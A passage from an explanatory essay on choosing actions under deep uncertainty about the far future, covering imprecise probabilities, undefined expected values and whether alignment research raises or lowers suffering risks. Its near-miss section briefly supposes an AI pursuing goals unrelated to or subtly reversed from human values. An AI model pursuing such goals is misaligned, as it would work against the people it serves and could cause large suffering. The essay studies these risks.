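| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

A has the better range on its own, but B does when the background is included, even though the choice does not affect the background. This is like letting suffering in a distant galaxy decide between two local risks. Vinding replies that the background may matter when people compare expected totals, and that a different graded measure might avoid the problem. So far, then, the general idea is more convincing than the formula.

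DiGiovanni mainly worries that the ends of the range are themselves too vague for anyone to say which side is larger. Vinding thinks the evidence favours some strategies enough to act on, especially research that improves people's estimates and building up money and skills that they can redirect later. DiGiovanni answers that even these could have large unintended effects on the future. The two disagree here about how strong the evidence is, which a better decision rule would not settle.

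The contest attracted 76 essays, and Vinding's shared second place. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds. Elliott Thornley won with an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities but denies that they leave every choice open. Suppose project X is worth 10 on one distribution and 0 on another, project Y is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and project Z is worth 4 on both. Tossing a coin between X and Y is worth 5 on both distributions, so it beats Z even by the maximality rule. Clifton liked the argument but thought it gave only weak support to the options it doesn't rule out, because a project can be best on one distribution and terrible on another.

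Vinding has also suggested ways to act even if long-run cluelessness is unavoidable. One is to give some weight to a moral view that counts only consequences people can realistically assess. If the unrestricted view recommends nothing, even a little weight on the restricted one can settle what to do, though the result may depend on which consequences count as assessable. Another, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, is to ask what a compassionate person would do. For example, a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people should stop them, whatever might follow in a thousand years. Both suggestions give more support to helping victims whose suffering people can foresee than to speculative work on s-risks, where the effects are hardest to assess.

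### An expected value that does not exist

The gamble between ever larger numbers of happy and miserable lives had precise probabilities but no expected value. Wilkinson starts with a similar one, the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, the result is worth 2ⁿ ÷ n, counted as a gain when *n* is odd and a loss when it is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

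1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. If every gain is followed by two losses, the same terms add up to about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. No order is the correct one, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson then describes a possible future with the same defect. Civilisation spreads to many places, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them out of one another's reach, so no local disaster can destroy them all. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out. Very large futures therefore become less likely only slowly as their size increases. In Wilkinson's simplified version, a future at least a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely. If life in these settlements could be good or bad on average, the expected good and the expected bad are both infinite, and subtracting one from the other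 gives no answer.

If there is any chance of infinite good and any chance of infinite suffering, expected value is undefined, even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. We could not then use expected value alone to show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals are equally good. A person who counts only suffering would face infinite expected suffering whatever they chose.

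Wilkinson considers these results absurd. One way to avoid them is to let extra value count for less and less as the total grows. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory, and argues that a strong enough extension can compare such options without any aversion to risk. The problem is therefore no reason to stop comparing actions, but the rule "maximise expected value" may need a supplement before it can guide any decision about the far future.

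### The size of a risk and the effect of an action

Tomasik's near-miss curve shows how the direction of an effect can be uncertain even for a project as well known as alignment research. With no such research, an AI would probably pursue something unrelated to people, and the chance of a near miss would be about zero. With perfect research, the AI would share human values, and the chance would again be zero. Between these extremes, the chance rises to a peak and then falls. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on, so nobody knows whether more research makes a near miss more or less likely.

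The curve covers only near misses, so the total risk may follow a different pattern. The next table uses invented probabilities for each kind of AI that could result, and two invented views of how dangerous each kind is. On view 1, the chance of an s-risk is 1% from an AI with an unrelated goal and 10% from a near miss. On view 2, these chances are 5% and 1%. On both views, the chance is 0.5% from an aligned AI.

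| Alignment research | Unrelated goal | Near miss | Aligned | Total s-risk, view 1 | Total s-risk, view 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Some | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| A lot | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On view 1, early research nearly triples the risk and later research brings it down again, while on view 2 every step of research lowers it. After a lot of research, the two views give almost the same risk, but they still differ on whether the research made things better.

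Conversely, a person may have no idea whether the chance of a reversed-sign failure is 1 in 30,000 or 1 in a billion and still be confident that checking the code for sign errors reduces that chance.

### When a cheap precaution is worth taking

Some precautions are worth taking whether or not tiny risks may be ignored. In an invented example, a company can spend $100,000 on independent checks before a $20 million training run. If the checks reduce the chance that a bug ruins the run from 3% to 1%, they save $400,000 on average. The checks might also prevent a catastrophe, but the company should pay for them even if it considers s-risks impossible.

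This case is easy because the checks cost little, they are much more likely to prevent the error than to cause it, and people with very different moral views want the software to work. A classical utilitarian, someone who cares only about suffering, and someone who ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 can all approve of them. DiGiovanni could still object that nobody knows the checks' effects over billions of years. But the company has ordinary reasons to take care with a powerful machine, and it can act on those reasons without estimating such distant effects.

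Other precautions meet only some of these conditions. Campaigning for concern about insects may take little effort, but Tomasik's worry about reversed goals makes it unclear whether it would raise or lower s-risks. Keeping a full description of human values out of an AI's goal is more likely to lower them, but the sacrifice could be large if it made the system much less useful.

A low cost doesn't justify a precaution by itself, because there is no limit to the number of threats people can imagine. Someone who spent five dollars on every threat they couldn't rule out would soon run out of money. If the checks cost $100,000 and saved only $60,000 in ordinary failures, preventing rarer disasters would have to be worth the other $40,000, and the company would need at least a rough estimate of how likely those disasters were. The case for a project that takes a whole career, or that helps only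 if one moral view is correct, depends far more on such estimates. Anyone who chooses such a project needs a reason to think it lowers the risk and a view on how much a very small reduction is worth.
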